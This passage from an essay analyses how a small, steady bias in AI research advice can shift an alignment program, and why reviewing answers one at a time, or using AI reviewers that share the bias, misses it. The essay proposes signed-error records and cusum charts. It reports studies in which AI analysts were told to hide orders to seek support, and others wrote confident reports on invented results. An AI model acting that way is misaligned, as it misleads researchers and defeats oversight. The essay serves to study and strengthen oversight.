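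Du and colleagues kept the eight levels, with 500 positions at the bottom and 10 at the top, and started with equal numbers of men and women at every level. In each promotion cycle, a random 15% of employees leave, and the employees with the best records at the level below are promoted to replace them. Employees build their records by working on projects, which succeed or fail at random. The model includes six kinds of bias, such as giving women less credit for a success and more blame for a failure. Gender explains 2.2% of the variance in credit, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. With all six biases, men held 84% of the top positions by the end.

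The most frequent biases had the largest effects. Unequal access to "stretch" projects, which count three times as much as ordinary ones, could change a career, but these projects were too rare to alter most levels of the company. This suggests that a research team should check more than the AI's few major recommendations. In the model, women who reached the top had more successes than the men there, because they had needed more to get there. Similarly, if an AI is biased against activation projects, the ones that survive should be better on average than the surviving behavioral projects.

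A research team might start with 1,024 equally good proposals, half of them behavioral. An AI scores them, rating behavioral proposals 0.1 standard deviations too high, and the team keeps the top half. After one round, 52% of the remaining proposals are behavioral. If the AI scores the remaining proposals from scratch each round and the team keeps halving the pool until one is left, that proposal has a 69% chance of being behavioral.

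These models need particular assumptions to produce large effects. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, rebuilt the 1996 model and found that the male advantage depends on:

- decades of typical promotion cycles;
- a constant gap between men's and women's average ratings, with equal variance within each group;
- employees leaving at random, at a low and constant rate.

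The long timescale matters less for an AI-assisted program, which can finish a round of selection in days. A constant gap is plausible if the team keeps the same AI and asks it similar questions, but less so if the AI's bias changes from one kind of question to another. The assumption that leaving is random fits research worst, because teams usually drop projects for poor results. Meldgin and colleagues found that the bias had less effect when leaving depended more strongly on performance. That should protect a research program too, provided the AI judges results more fairly than it judges proposals. If the same bias affects how it interprets results, dropping the projects it rates weakest could add to the bias.

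They also found that a difference in variance between groups can matter more than a difference in averages. If an AI's scores for probe proposals vary more than its scores for behavioral ones, probes could win most of the places in a program that picks a few winners from a large pool, even if the AI slightly underrates them on average. That would partly offset the hot stove effect, which works against variable options when a team cuts back after early disappointments.

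The number of rounds also matters. *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) simulated companies with five, six and seven levels. Women generally did better in the upper levels of the smaller companies, where employees face fewer competitions on the way up. Even a 5% bias, on its own, left women with more than 17% of the upper positions, the share the model was meant to reproduce. A small bias can therefore contribute to a large gap without explaining all of it.

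### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

In the promotion models, nobody learns anything about the candidates who lose. In science, by contrast, researchers are supposed to keep testing a claim until the evidence settles it. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson et al., 2016) models what happens when part of that evidence is missing.

In Nissen and colleagues' model, researchers test one claim repeatedly, usually with different experiments. Journals publish positive results more often than negative ones. Readers see only the published results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, without allowing for the unpublished ones. Once they are confident enough, they treat the claim as a fact and stop testing it ("canonization"). If their confidence falls far enough, they discard the claim.

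In one of their examples, readers start out giving a false claim a 10% chance of being true. A test comes out positive 20% of the time for a false claim and 60% for a true one, so each published positive result multiplies the odds on the claim by three, and each negative one halves them. Researchers publish every positive result but only 10% of the negative ones, so 71% of the published tests are positive. Ten publications would typically include seven positive results and three negative ones, enough to move the odds from 9 to 1 against the claim to about 30 to 1 in its favor.

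Publication rates this low occur in practice. Nissen and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. It found that 37 of the 38 positive trials were published as positive, but only three of the 24 negative trials were published as negative. Another five negative trials were published in a form that made them look positive.

An AI could filter results in a similar way within a team by deciding which ones to write up, mention in the notes or follow up. But a slight bias toward positive results would not be enough to spread the false claim in this example. The published record raises belief in the claim only if researchers publish fewer than about 40% of the negative results. An AI that reported 45 negative results for every 55 positive ones, given equal numbers of each, would be well above that threshold, and readers would still tend to reject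 the claim.

When tests are weaker, much less filtering is needed to make a false claim look true. Suppose each test gives the right answer only 55% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Belief in a false claim then tends to rise if the team keeps fewer than 82% of its negative results, which is almost exactly the lean of 45 to 55. Many questions in alignment research, such as whether an honesty score on a small model reveals anything about a larger one, have only weak tests. For these, a slight preference for passing on good news could be enough to establish a false claim. It would take many results, though, and the calculation assumes that readers never suspect any are missing.

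### Biased fields without dishonest researchers

Selection can also act on researchers. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, use a formal model and the history of medicine to argue that industry funding can bias a field without corrupting anyone in it. They assume that researchers use different methods and that the field rewards merit. A company can then support honest researchers whose usual methods happen to favor its product. The money lets them do more work without changing their methods, so their results make up a larger share of what the field knows.

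Suppose half the laboratories in a field study activations and half study behavior. Extra funding lets each behavioral laboratory publish 10% more, and new researchers choose a method in proportion to how much work each group publishes. The ratio of behavioral to activation work would then grow by 10% with each generation. Behavioral work would make up 72% of the field after ten generations and 92% after 25.

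An AI adviser could have the same effect without any commercial motive. If its recommendations of experiments, papers or collaborators slightly favor behavioral tests, researchers who already work on those tests will get more done. No one has to change their mind about which method is better, so an investigation into misconduct or pressure would find nothing.

Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding, an obvious remedy, can make the problem worse unless it comes with further restrictions. For instance, a neutral funder who rewards past output would give most to the laboratories that the earlier money had made productive. Similarly, if a team replaced its AI with an unbiased one that judged each approach by its publications, the new AI could carry the old bias forward.

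A case from medicine shows how selective attention can affect funding. In *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced the history of the claim that beta-amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis and damages them. He found 242 papers that discussed the claim, connected by 675 citations. Four early papers with original data supported it, and six had data that contradicted or weakened it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, compared with about two each for the other six.

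Many later papers repeated the claim without adding data, and some cited a hypothesis as if it were fact. Greenberg also obtained grant applications that the US National Institutes of Health had funded and found the same distortions there, sometimes as part of the case for funding. Citation had therefore helped determine which research got money. The case covers one claim about one rare disease, and the preference for supporting papers was large, so it can't show that a slight preference would have had the same result. It does show that published contrary evidence can have little influence on what a field does next.

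### What limits the effect

Most fields keep pursuing more than one approach, partly because no team decides for everyone. If ten independent teams applied the ten-result rule with unbiased advisers, the chance that all of them would drop activations would be about one in a thousand. If five teams had advisers with a 55% preference for behavioral tests and the other five had advisers with the same preference for activations, the chance would be about one in 80,000. As long as one team keeps working on activations, its results can bring the others back.

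If all ten teams use an AI that picks behavioral tests 55% of the time, the chance that all of them drop activations rises to 28%. This still assumes that the teams' choices are independent. Teams that ask the same model similar questions will also share some of its random errors, which makes them more likely to all choose the same direction. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models tend to make the same errors, so using several models offers only some protection. Rival teams probably help less than their number suggests, unless some choose their directions without consulting these models.

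Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a "Collective Hot Stove Effect" in valuations that a group forms together. Denrell gives the example of online reviews. Buyers avoid products with poor reviews, so few people write the new reviews that would correct the average. If a widely used model rates probes poorly, its answers could act like a poor review that every team reads. Teams that followed its advice would produce little evidence to change that rating.

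Cheap experiments also limit the effect, because a team can afford to recheck options that look unpromising. In Denrell's example, the learner takes one more sample after a bad start. Taking five instead would shrink the average error from 0.14 to about 0.03. AI agents make many experiments cheaper, whichever model a team uses, so this protection could become stronger. But low costs don't help if nobody proposes the experiment, and the AI proposals that Zhong and colleagues studied covered far fewer tasks than human papers did. A team may also abandon an idea after one small, cheap test goes badly, which is how the hot stove effect begins. Lower costs protect against this only if the team spends some of the savings on repeating tests that went badly. The experiments that matter most for alignment may also remain expensive, because they require large models.

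Researchers also have a reason to attack popular claims, since overturning one can make a career. Nissen and colleagues found that true and false claims are easier to tell apart if negative results become easier to publish as a claim approaches acceptance. In their example, journals publish only 10% of negative results while a false claim is obscure, but belief in it would start to fall if they published well over 40% once most readers believed it.

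This incentive comes from journals, employers and colleagues, so it can survive even if everyone uses the same models. A researcher who wants to refute a consensus can ask an AI to find its weakest point, and the AI may do so quickly and well. But the models in Kanke's study tended to give high rankings to experiments that were likely to pass, so researchers who only ask what to do next may get few suggestions that attempt a refutation. Reviewers who rely on the same models may also find a contrary result less convincing than a familiar one. Within a company, the incentive may not exist. A team with a deadline for a safety assessment gains little by reviving an approach it dropped six months earlier, and perhaps nobody outside the company knows that the approach was an option.

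## Why reviewing answers one at a time misses the drift

On most teams, someone reads each AI answer before the team acts on it. This review stops many bad answers, but a small bias gets through even if the reviewer is careful and knows the subject well.

### Counting rejections

A hypothetical reviewer, better than any real one, knows the ideal answer to every question and rejects any answer more than 3*s* (30 hours in the running example) above or below it. If errors follow a bell curve, this reviewer rejects 0.27% of an unbiased adviser's answers and about 0.28% of the answers from an AI with a bias of 0.1. Over 10,000 reviews, that is about 27 rejections for the unbiased adviser and 28 for the AI. Chance typically moves such a count by about five, so the reviewer would need some 600,000 reviews before the difference was even twice the typical effect of chance.

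The bias changes the count so little because the threshold has two sides. The bias pushes some extra answers past the limit on the behavioral side, but it keeps almost as many from passing the limit on the activations side. The net change in the count is proportional to the square of the bias, so halving the bias leaves only a quarter of the change to detect.

With a stricter threshold, the reviewer rejects more answers, but nearly all of the extra rejections are due to noise. For the last column, we assume that the team asks the AI again whenever the reviewer rejects an answer.

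| Largest error the reviewer accepts | Rejections per 10,000 answers, unbiased adviser | Rejections per 10,000 answers, biased AI | Drift after 400 accepted answers (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours (3*s*) | 27 | 28 | 389 |
| 20 hours (2*s*) | 455 | 466 | 309 |
| 10 hours (1*s*) | 3,173 | 3,197 | 116 |
| 5 hours (0.5*s*) | 6,171 | 6,188 | 32 |

At a threshold of 10 hours, the reviewer sends back 3,197 of the biased AI's answers, but would have sent back 3,173 from an unbiased adviser. The rejection count is most informative at a threshold of about 15 hours, and even then the reviewer needs about 120,000 reviews to detect the bias.

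Strict review reduces drift even if the reviewer never learns that the AI is biased. Rejecting answers outside the 20-hour band of competent disagreement removes about a quarter of the 400 hours of drift, and a 10-hour limit removes almost three-quarters. But these figures assume the reviewer knows every ideal answer, in which case the team wouldn't need the AI. A more realistic reviewer might misjudge the ideal by about 10 hours, at random, each time. With the 10-hour limit, this reviewer would reject 48% of the answers and still let through 58% of the bias, or about 230 hours of drift.

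A verdict of "accept" or "reject" also leaves out the direction of the error, the most useful thing the reviewer could record. If the imaginary reviewer noted only which side of the ideal each answer fell on, 10,000 answers from the biased AI would split about 5,398 to 4,602. An unbiased adviser's answers would split evenly, give or take about 50. These notes would reveal the bias after about 630 answers, by the same standard that requires 120,000 or more rejection verdicts. Control charts and other aggregate tests depend on a record of signed errors.

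### Errors in one direction that pass the checks

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) show how errors in data analysis can share a direction and still pass review. They had six models analyze 12 years of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to combine the yearly files, find people who had been appointed to the same position before, and calculate how often each department reappointed people. The researchers ran each of 48 combinations of model, prompt and settings ten times, for 480 attempts.

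The outputs almost always passed the validity checks for the right columns, data types and ranges of values. Many of the estimated reappointment rates also matched those of a human analyst, but where they differed, the AI's rate was nearly always lower. The differences arose mostly during data preparation, when the models had to decide how to sort records, what to do with missing values and which files to include. Some of these choices push the rate down. For example, if a model skips one year's file, someone first appointed that year will look like a newcomer when they are reappointed.

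The checks in this study were weak, and a reviewer who read the code might have objected to a skipped file. Cui and Alexander also note that an estimate can differ from the human analyst's without being wrong. Most of the attempts still reached the analyst's main conclusion, that the reappointment rate had no significant relationship with the number of appointments. But a range check would accept a reappointment rate of either 30% or 35% every time.

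### When the standard moves with the program

Reviewers rarely know the ideal answer, so they compare each answer with something they know, often the current plan. A reviewer who has just approved spending 60% of next week's hours on behavioral tests probably won't find an answer that suggests 61% strange.

If the reviewer accepts any step of up to *t* from the program's current position, *n* steps can move the program by *n* × *t*. Suppose the team starts by splitting its work evenly between activations and behavior, and the reviewer approves each weekly plan if its split is within one percentage point of the last. If every plan moves half a point toward behavior, the reviewer approves them all, and after 100 weeks the team does no work on activations. Measuring the same one-point tolerance from the original split would have stopped the shift at 51% behavior. Comparing each plan only with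 the last is much less dangerous without a bias, because 100 half-point steps in random directions would typically shift the split by only about five points.

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce illustrated the problem in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) with a coffee drinker who prefers one cube of sugar to five. He imagined giving the drinker 401 cups ranging from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighboring cups and so has no preference between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last. Someone can therefore be indifferent to every step but not to the whole change.

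Luce called this kind of preference a semiorder. In its simplest form, every option has a value, and a person prefers one option to another only if its value is higher by more than a fixed threshold. A reviewer with such a threshold can approve 400 small changes without contradiction and still object to their total, but a reviewer who checks answers one at a time is never asked about the total.

The philosopher Warren Quinn's 1990 paper *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* describes a man who wears a device that gives him a constant electric current. It has 1,001 settings, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never go back down. Each offer looks worth taking, yet if he keeps accepting, he ends up in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to get back to zero. Quinn's solution is that the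 man should choose a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will still look attractive then.

A research team also has a reason for each step. This week's behavioral test might reuse last week's code, while the probe needs new labels. Unlike the self-torturer, the team can usually go back, at least until it loses the people or tools that the neglected approach needs. But it can't judge how far it has drifted as easily as the self-torturer, who remembers being free of pain, because it has never seen the program that unbiased advice would have produced. It can compare its current split of effort with the original one, but some of the change may be a sensible response to new results. A reviewer who held the team to the original plan would block those good changes along with the drift.

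### Do people really miss gradual change?

The best-known experiment on gradual change in what people approve is no longer reliable evidence. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked 76 people to approve or reject estimates of the money in a jar of pennies, which always held about $10. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they believed it was within 10% of the true amount. For half of the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by 40 cents a round to the same $14, passing the 10% limit by the fourth round.

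Participants earned 4% of every estimate they approved, so a $14 estimate paid 56 cents. They also faced a one-in-ten chance of a check, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was too far off. Based on this and three other experiments, Gino and Bazerman reported that people were more likely to accept inflated estimates when they had risen gradually. In February 2025, however, Bazerman wrote that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. He said that a direct replication of one of the studies, in which he took part, had not confirmed the original result, and that he had never had access to the raw data.

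The failed replication doesn't affect the logic of the moving standard, because *n* × *t* follows from the rule the reviewer uses. But it leaves open how often reviewers use such a rule. Gino and Bazerman also cited vision research by Daniel Simons in which people often failed to notice gradual changes right in front of them. That evidence is separate, but noticing a change in a picture is a different task from judging a research plan.

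Physics offers better evidence of a related problem, in which experts check each result carefully but miss an error that many of the results share. *Systematic errors in physical constants*, an article in the magazine Physics Today, reports that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their values almost always differed by many times the error that either had estimated. Each laboratory had calculated its error from its own procedure, so it could not detect an error that the procedure introduced every time.

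In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff checked how often published estimates were off by more than their stated errors implied. For 306 estimates of the properties of particles, they used each stated error to calculate a range that should have contained the true value 98% of the time. When they compared these ranges with later, more accurate values, 7% of the ranges missed the value instead of the expected 2%. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share that missed ran from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

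These were measurements of fixed quantities by experts who had good reason to look for mistakes. A research team deciding whether to spend a week on probes has no fixed quantity to measure, so it can't find out later how wrong it was. But the figures don't show that physicists used a moving standard. They would look the same if each laboratory had ignored earlier results and overlooked flaws in its own equipment.

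### What an AI auditor let through

AI agents can now write research analyses faster than people can read them, so some of the review will fall to AI. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested how much an AI auditor can do in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. They gave AI analysts a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and left the rest of the analysis to them. One hypothesis was that soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and another was that AI help makes programmers slower. The third concerned whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely.

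The analysts ran on four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. They also had one of five personas:

- a neutral statistician;
- a skeptic who suspected that the hypothesis was false;
- an enthusiast who was convinced that it was true;
- an analyst with orders to search for the strongest defensible support for the hypothesis;
- an analyst with the same orders, who also had to keep them out of the report and reach the goal by any means.

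The auditor read the full record of each run, including the code, and scored it on 13 criteria, such as whether the analysis suited the study design and whether the conclusion followed from the estimate. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The auditor did detect at least some of the personas' effects. Runs by the first three personas failed 21% to 23% of the time, compared with 53% and 57% for the two that searched for support.

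The approved analyses still disagreed. Among these, the share that found the hypothesis supported differed between the skeptic and the analyst who sought support by any means by 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 points for the programming question. The conclusions also varied with the underlying model. The personas' statistical results were even further apart before the auditor removed the failed runs.

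The approved analyses differed in choices where a reviewer could accept either option. On the television question, the skeptic usually weighted the survey responses to match the sampling design, while the analyst seeking support preferred simpler, unweighted models. On the programming question, the analyst seeking support removed outliers much more often. In the soccer data, the skeptic more often allowed for repeated observations of the same player, which increases the uncertainty. Human experts disagree about such choices too. In an earlier project with the same soccer data, 20 of 29 research teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

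The 34 to 66 point gaps are a poor guide to unintended bias because they come from instructions no honest team would give. The skeptic and enthusiast instructions are more relevant. They told the analysts that a hypothesis was implausible or plausible, without ordering them to search for support, and shifted the results only modestly. This is good news for a team worried that the wording of its requests will bias the AI's analysis toward the result the team hopes for.

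But a modest shift can be enough to cause drift. Five percentage points on a yes-or-no question correspond to a *d* of about 0.1. Each persona had an average of about 220 approved runs per dataset, so the standard error of a difference between two personas would be nearly five points. A study of this size can easily detect a 34-point gap, but it could miss a bias as large as the one in the running example.

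Another weakness of the audit's design is that the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. Its runs failed least often, at 18%, compared with 26% to 48% for the others. Sonnet may have done better work, since many of the Qwen failures came from basic errors such as cut-off reports and wrong variables. Two of the researchers also read a sample of the runs and found no major disagreement with the auditor. Still, a model that makes a questionable choice as an analyst may well accept the same choice as an auditor.

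In fewer than 1% of the analyses, the analyst confused the direction of the result, for instance by reporting support for a hypothesis when the estimate pointed the other way. The auditor checked whether conclusions followed from the results, but it did not reliably catch these errors. Bertran and colleagues corrected them with a simple program that compared the sign of each estimate with the direction the hypothesis predicted.

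Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, found that an AI's own confidence is a poor guide to which of its analyses deserve a closer look. They had GPT-5.2-Codex analyze 11 datasets repeatedly, with small changes that shouldn't affect the conclusion, and rate its answer to a yes-or-no question from 0 to 100. The confidence it reported did not match how stable its conclusions were.

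For one dataset, about schools, the ratings averaged 55.8, a weak "yes," with a standard deviation of about 20. They overlapped noticeably with the ratings the model gave after Rewolinski and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. A reviewer with only one of these reports would have seen a polished argument for "yes" or "no," with no sign that the next run might produce the opposite answer.

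### Reviewers who share the bias

So far the reviewer has been neutral. Suppose instead that the reviewer shares the AI's lean and places the ideal answer one hour too far toward behavioral tests. The AI's answers then fall evenly around the reviewer's ideal. With the 20-hour band, drift rises from 309 hours back to the full 400, and the reviewer rejects slightly more answers from an unbiased adviser than from the biased AI. If the reviewer leans by three hours, review increases the drift to about 580 hours.

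AI reviewers often share errors with the AI whose work they review. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

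Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or were similar in size. More accurate models were also more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. So if a team replaces its reviewer with a better model, the new reviewer may make fewer mistakes but share more of them with the model it reviews.

Kim and colleagues also showed how such errors pass review. They had one model act as reviewer by using its answers as the answer key for the others. When another model made the same mistake as the reviewer, the reviewer marked the answer correct, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. Similarly, a reviewer that shares the AI's preference for behavioral tests may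 approve biased suggestions and object to better ones.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market to measure what happens when many decision-makers use similar models. Each of 20 companies picked a language model at random, had it rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if the rankings were random and independent. Some of the difference is reasonable, since any model should give a low rank to an applicant who is a poor match for the job. But if one model undervalues a good research proposal, other models are more likely to undervalue it too, so sending it to 19 more models would help less than getting 19 independent reviews.

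Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether an AI judge favors models that resemble it. They first needed a measure of similarity that didn't simply reward two models for both being accurate. Let *A* be how often two models agree, and let *E* be how often they would agree if they had the same accuracy but made their errors independently. The similarity is then:

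(*A* − *E*)/(1 − *E*)

Two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% of them if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is about 0.42. Goel and colleagues calculated *A* from the probabilities that models give to each option, so that a near tie doesn't count as a firm disagreement.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this was deserved, because the more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. In one example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time.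 Yet when both answered the same questions as multiple choice, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty probably doesn't explain this, because models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Goel and colleagues warn that these are correlations. Showing that similarity causes the favoritism would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

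Both 2025 studies used models that are now old and mostly multiple-choice questions, but newer results support the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Hossain and colleagues found that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random starting point of training did not remove the shared errors among their judges.

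A shared error causes drift only if it also has a consistent direction, and most of these studies didn't look for one. Kohli found one in a study where nine judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, and about half of those errors came from seeing a contradiction where most human readers saw none. Only 16.5% of all the pairs were contradictions. Even when all nine judges gave the same verdict, they were right only 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

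Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as giving more weight to accurate judges. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, so the way votes are combined matters little when all the judges make the same mistake.

More reviewers can still be better than one. The panel of 21 judges in *SynthAVE* was more accurate than any of its members, though their votes were worth fewer than three independent ones. Adding a model from a new family helped more than giving an existing one a new prompt. For drift, though, a panel helps mostly by reducing the reviewers' noise. If all its members lean toward behavioral tests, their combined verdict will too, and the team may trust that verdict more because so many models agreed.

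People are probably more independent reviewers than AI models. Kohli's nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes on the main dataset, while human annotators were worth about 5.8 by the same measure. But this advantage may shrink as people work with AI, since participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiments gradually picked up the AI's bias. Reviewers may also have less time for each answer if the volume of AI research grows, as Bowkis and colleagues expect.

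### What review of single answers catches

Per-answer review is much better at catching large errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, because each caught some errors others missed. Voting is less useful when reviewers make the same mistakes, but if the team investigates every problem any reviewer raises, only one reviewer needs to see the error.

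The drawback of this approach is false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. The results also depend on the errors and how researchers score them. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined reviews by different models matched only 56.7% of the errors the researcher had planted in AI-generated code and analysis.

In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of adding a mistake. Drift also leaves gaps, so when a team's AI favors behavioral tests, the clearest sign may be the probe experiments that nobody ran, which won't appear in any of the papers under review.

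There is less evidence on how well people review AI-written alignment research. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers flawed AI outputs to see whether they notice the flaws without being told. The author has not run the test and doubts it would work in its current form. A working version would help show whether reviewers catch large errors, and reviewers who miss simple flaws are unlikely to find subtle ones. It would reveal little about whether they can detect a lean of one hour, because a lean that small makes no single answer flawed.

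An AI auditor can also stop some serious failures. In early trials by Bertran and colleagues, a technical fault kept some analysts from opening their data files, and they wrote confident reports about invented results. Because the auditor has access to the full record, it can check whether the numbers in a report came from code that ran.

Catching large errors can also reduce drift. If the one-hour bias came entirely from 50-hour errors in 2% of the answers, a reviewer who knows the ideal and applies the 20-hour band would reject 99.9% of those answers, and nearly all of the drift would disappear. An aggregate test is much worse than this reviewer at finding a single 50-hour error. In a set of 400 answers, one such error moves the average by an eighth of an hour, while noise typically moves it by half an hour.

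## What testing many answers together can detect

Reviewers can detect a small bias through the reviews they already do if they record each answer's signed error, in hours, along with the verdict. The average of enough entries can reveal a bias of one hour, although a single entry reveals almost nothing.

### How many answers it takes

If the noise in one answer has a standard deviation of *s*, the noise in the average of *n* independent answers has a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*, known as the standard error. An unbiased AI's average falls more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5% of the time, so the team can flag any average beyond that for possible bias. This is a two-sided 5% test because it can detect bias in either direction.

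A bias of exactly 1.96 standard errors would set off the alarm only half the time, since noise is as likely to pull the average below the threshold as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the bias has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. The bias is *d* × √*n* standard errors, so the team needs:

*n* = 7.85/*d*²

By then the program has drifted by *n* × *d*, which is 7.85/*d* in units of the noise. Halving the bias therefore quadruples the number of answers needed and doubles the drift at detection. With 10 hours of noise per answer, the figures are:

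| Bias (*d*) | Answers needed | Drift by then (hours) | Time at 400 answers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 | 157 | 1 month |
| 0.2 | 196 | 393 | 6 months |
| 0.1 | 785 | 785 | 2 years |
| 0.05 | 3,140 | 1,570 | 8 years |
| 0.02 | 19,600 | 3,930 | 49 years |

In a long enough program, the smallest biases do the most damage before anyone finds them. In a single year of 400 answers, though, a *d* of 0.02 causes only 80 hours of drift.

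A team with a fixed number of answers, *N*, can use the same formula to work out how small a bias its test can detect. The test has less than an 80% chance of detecting a bias below 2.8/√*N*, and less than a 50% chance of detecting one below 1.96/√*N*. For 400 answers, these limits are about 0.14 and 0.10. The team in the running example, where *d* is 0.1, has about a 52% chance of detecting the bias by the end of the year, when it has already misplaced 400 hours.

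The accumulated bias outgrows the noise after 1/*d*² answers, but detecting it reliably takes nearly eight times as many. In the running example, the bias probably determines the program's direction from about the 100th answer, but the team can't count on detecting it until about the 785th.

The figures are similar for choices between two options. If the AI picks behavioral tests 55% of the time when it should pick them 50% of the time, the team needs about 780 choices to detect the bias, which will have changed about 39 of them by then. That may be tolerable if the team is still pursuing both approaches. But a team that drops an approach once it falls ten results behind does so after 76 choices on average, long before the test is likely to detect the bias.

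The number of answers needed to detect a bias can vary widely, even within essay grading. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) calculated how many essays it took before a 95% confidence interval for the average grading error excluded zero. On one set of essays, where the models graded about 1.0 too low on average, it typically took five. On another set, with one prompt, it took 515 essays in one sample and 1,460 in the other. These correspond to a *d* of roughly 0.09 and 0.05, so biases as small as the one in the running example occur in real AI judgments.

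The formula assumes that reviewers know every ideal answer. If a reviewer misjudges the ideal by 10 hours at random, the variance of the recorded errors doubles, and so does the number of answers needed, to 1,570. A reviewer with perfect judgment who records only which side of the ideal each answer falls on needs about 1,230. (The figure of 630 given earlier for such a record provides only about a 50% chance of detection.)

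The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which Bowkis and colleagues give reason to doubt. If the team asks its questions in batches of ten about the same dataset, and the errors within a batch have a correlation of 0.2, it needs 2.8 times as many answers, about 2,200. If it ignores the correlation, it will also raise too many false alarms.

### Watching the answers as they arrive

A team will want to check its records before it has hundreds of answers, but repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If the team runs the 5% test every week for 50 weeks, an unbiased AI will fail at least once about 32% of the time. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* has a similar weakness because it enlarged each sample until the interval excluded zero, so some of its sample sizes may be too low.

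Factories have long needed to detect small, lasting errors without stopping production for every chance fluctuation. The simplest control chart plots one measurement at a time and signals when a point falls more than three standard deviations from the target. The reviewer who rejects any answer more than 30 hours from the ideal uses a similar rule. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum chart, or cusum, which keeps a running total instead. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that a chart based only on the current point leaves out recent history, which is most useful when a shift is small but persistent.

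To run a cusum, the team divides each signed error by *s* and updates a total that starts at zero:

new total = old total + error − allowance

If the running total is negative, the team resets it to zero. The allowance, which textbooks call *k* (unrelated to the correction rate), is usually half the shift the team wants to detect. Without a bias, the allowance pulls the total back toward zero. With a large enough bias, the errors outpace the allowance and the total climbs until it passes a limit, *h*. A second total tracks errors in the other direction.

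*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives an example with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5. The first seven measurements come from a process that is on target, and the process then shifts upward by about 1.3 standard deviations:

| Measurement | Error (in standard deviations) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
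| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

At measurement 8, for example, the total is 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5, or 1.59. The cusum signals at measurement 12, the fifth after the shift. The single-point chart never signals, because every measurement is less than 2.2 standard deviations from the target.

Engineers compare charts by their average run length, the average number of measurements before a signal. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short when something is. The figures in the table below come from *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from the statistics software maker JMP, except the one for the single-point chart at a shift of 0.1, which was calculated here. The cusum has the same settings as in the example.

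| Lasting shift (in standard deviations) | Single-point chart | Cusum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.1 | 353 | 349 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

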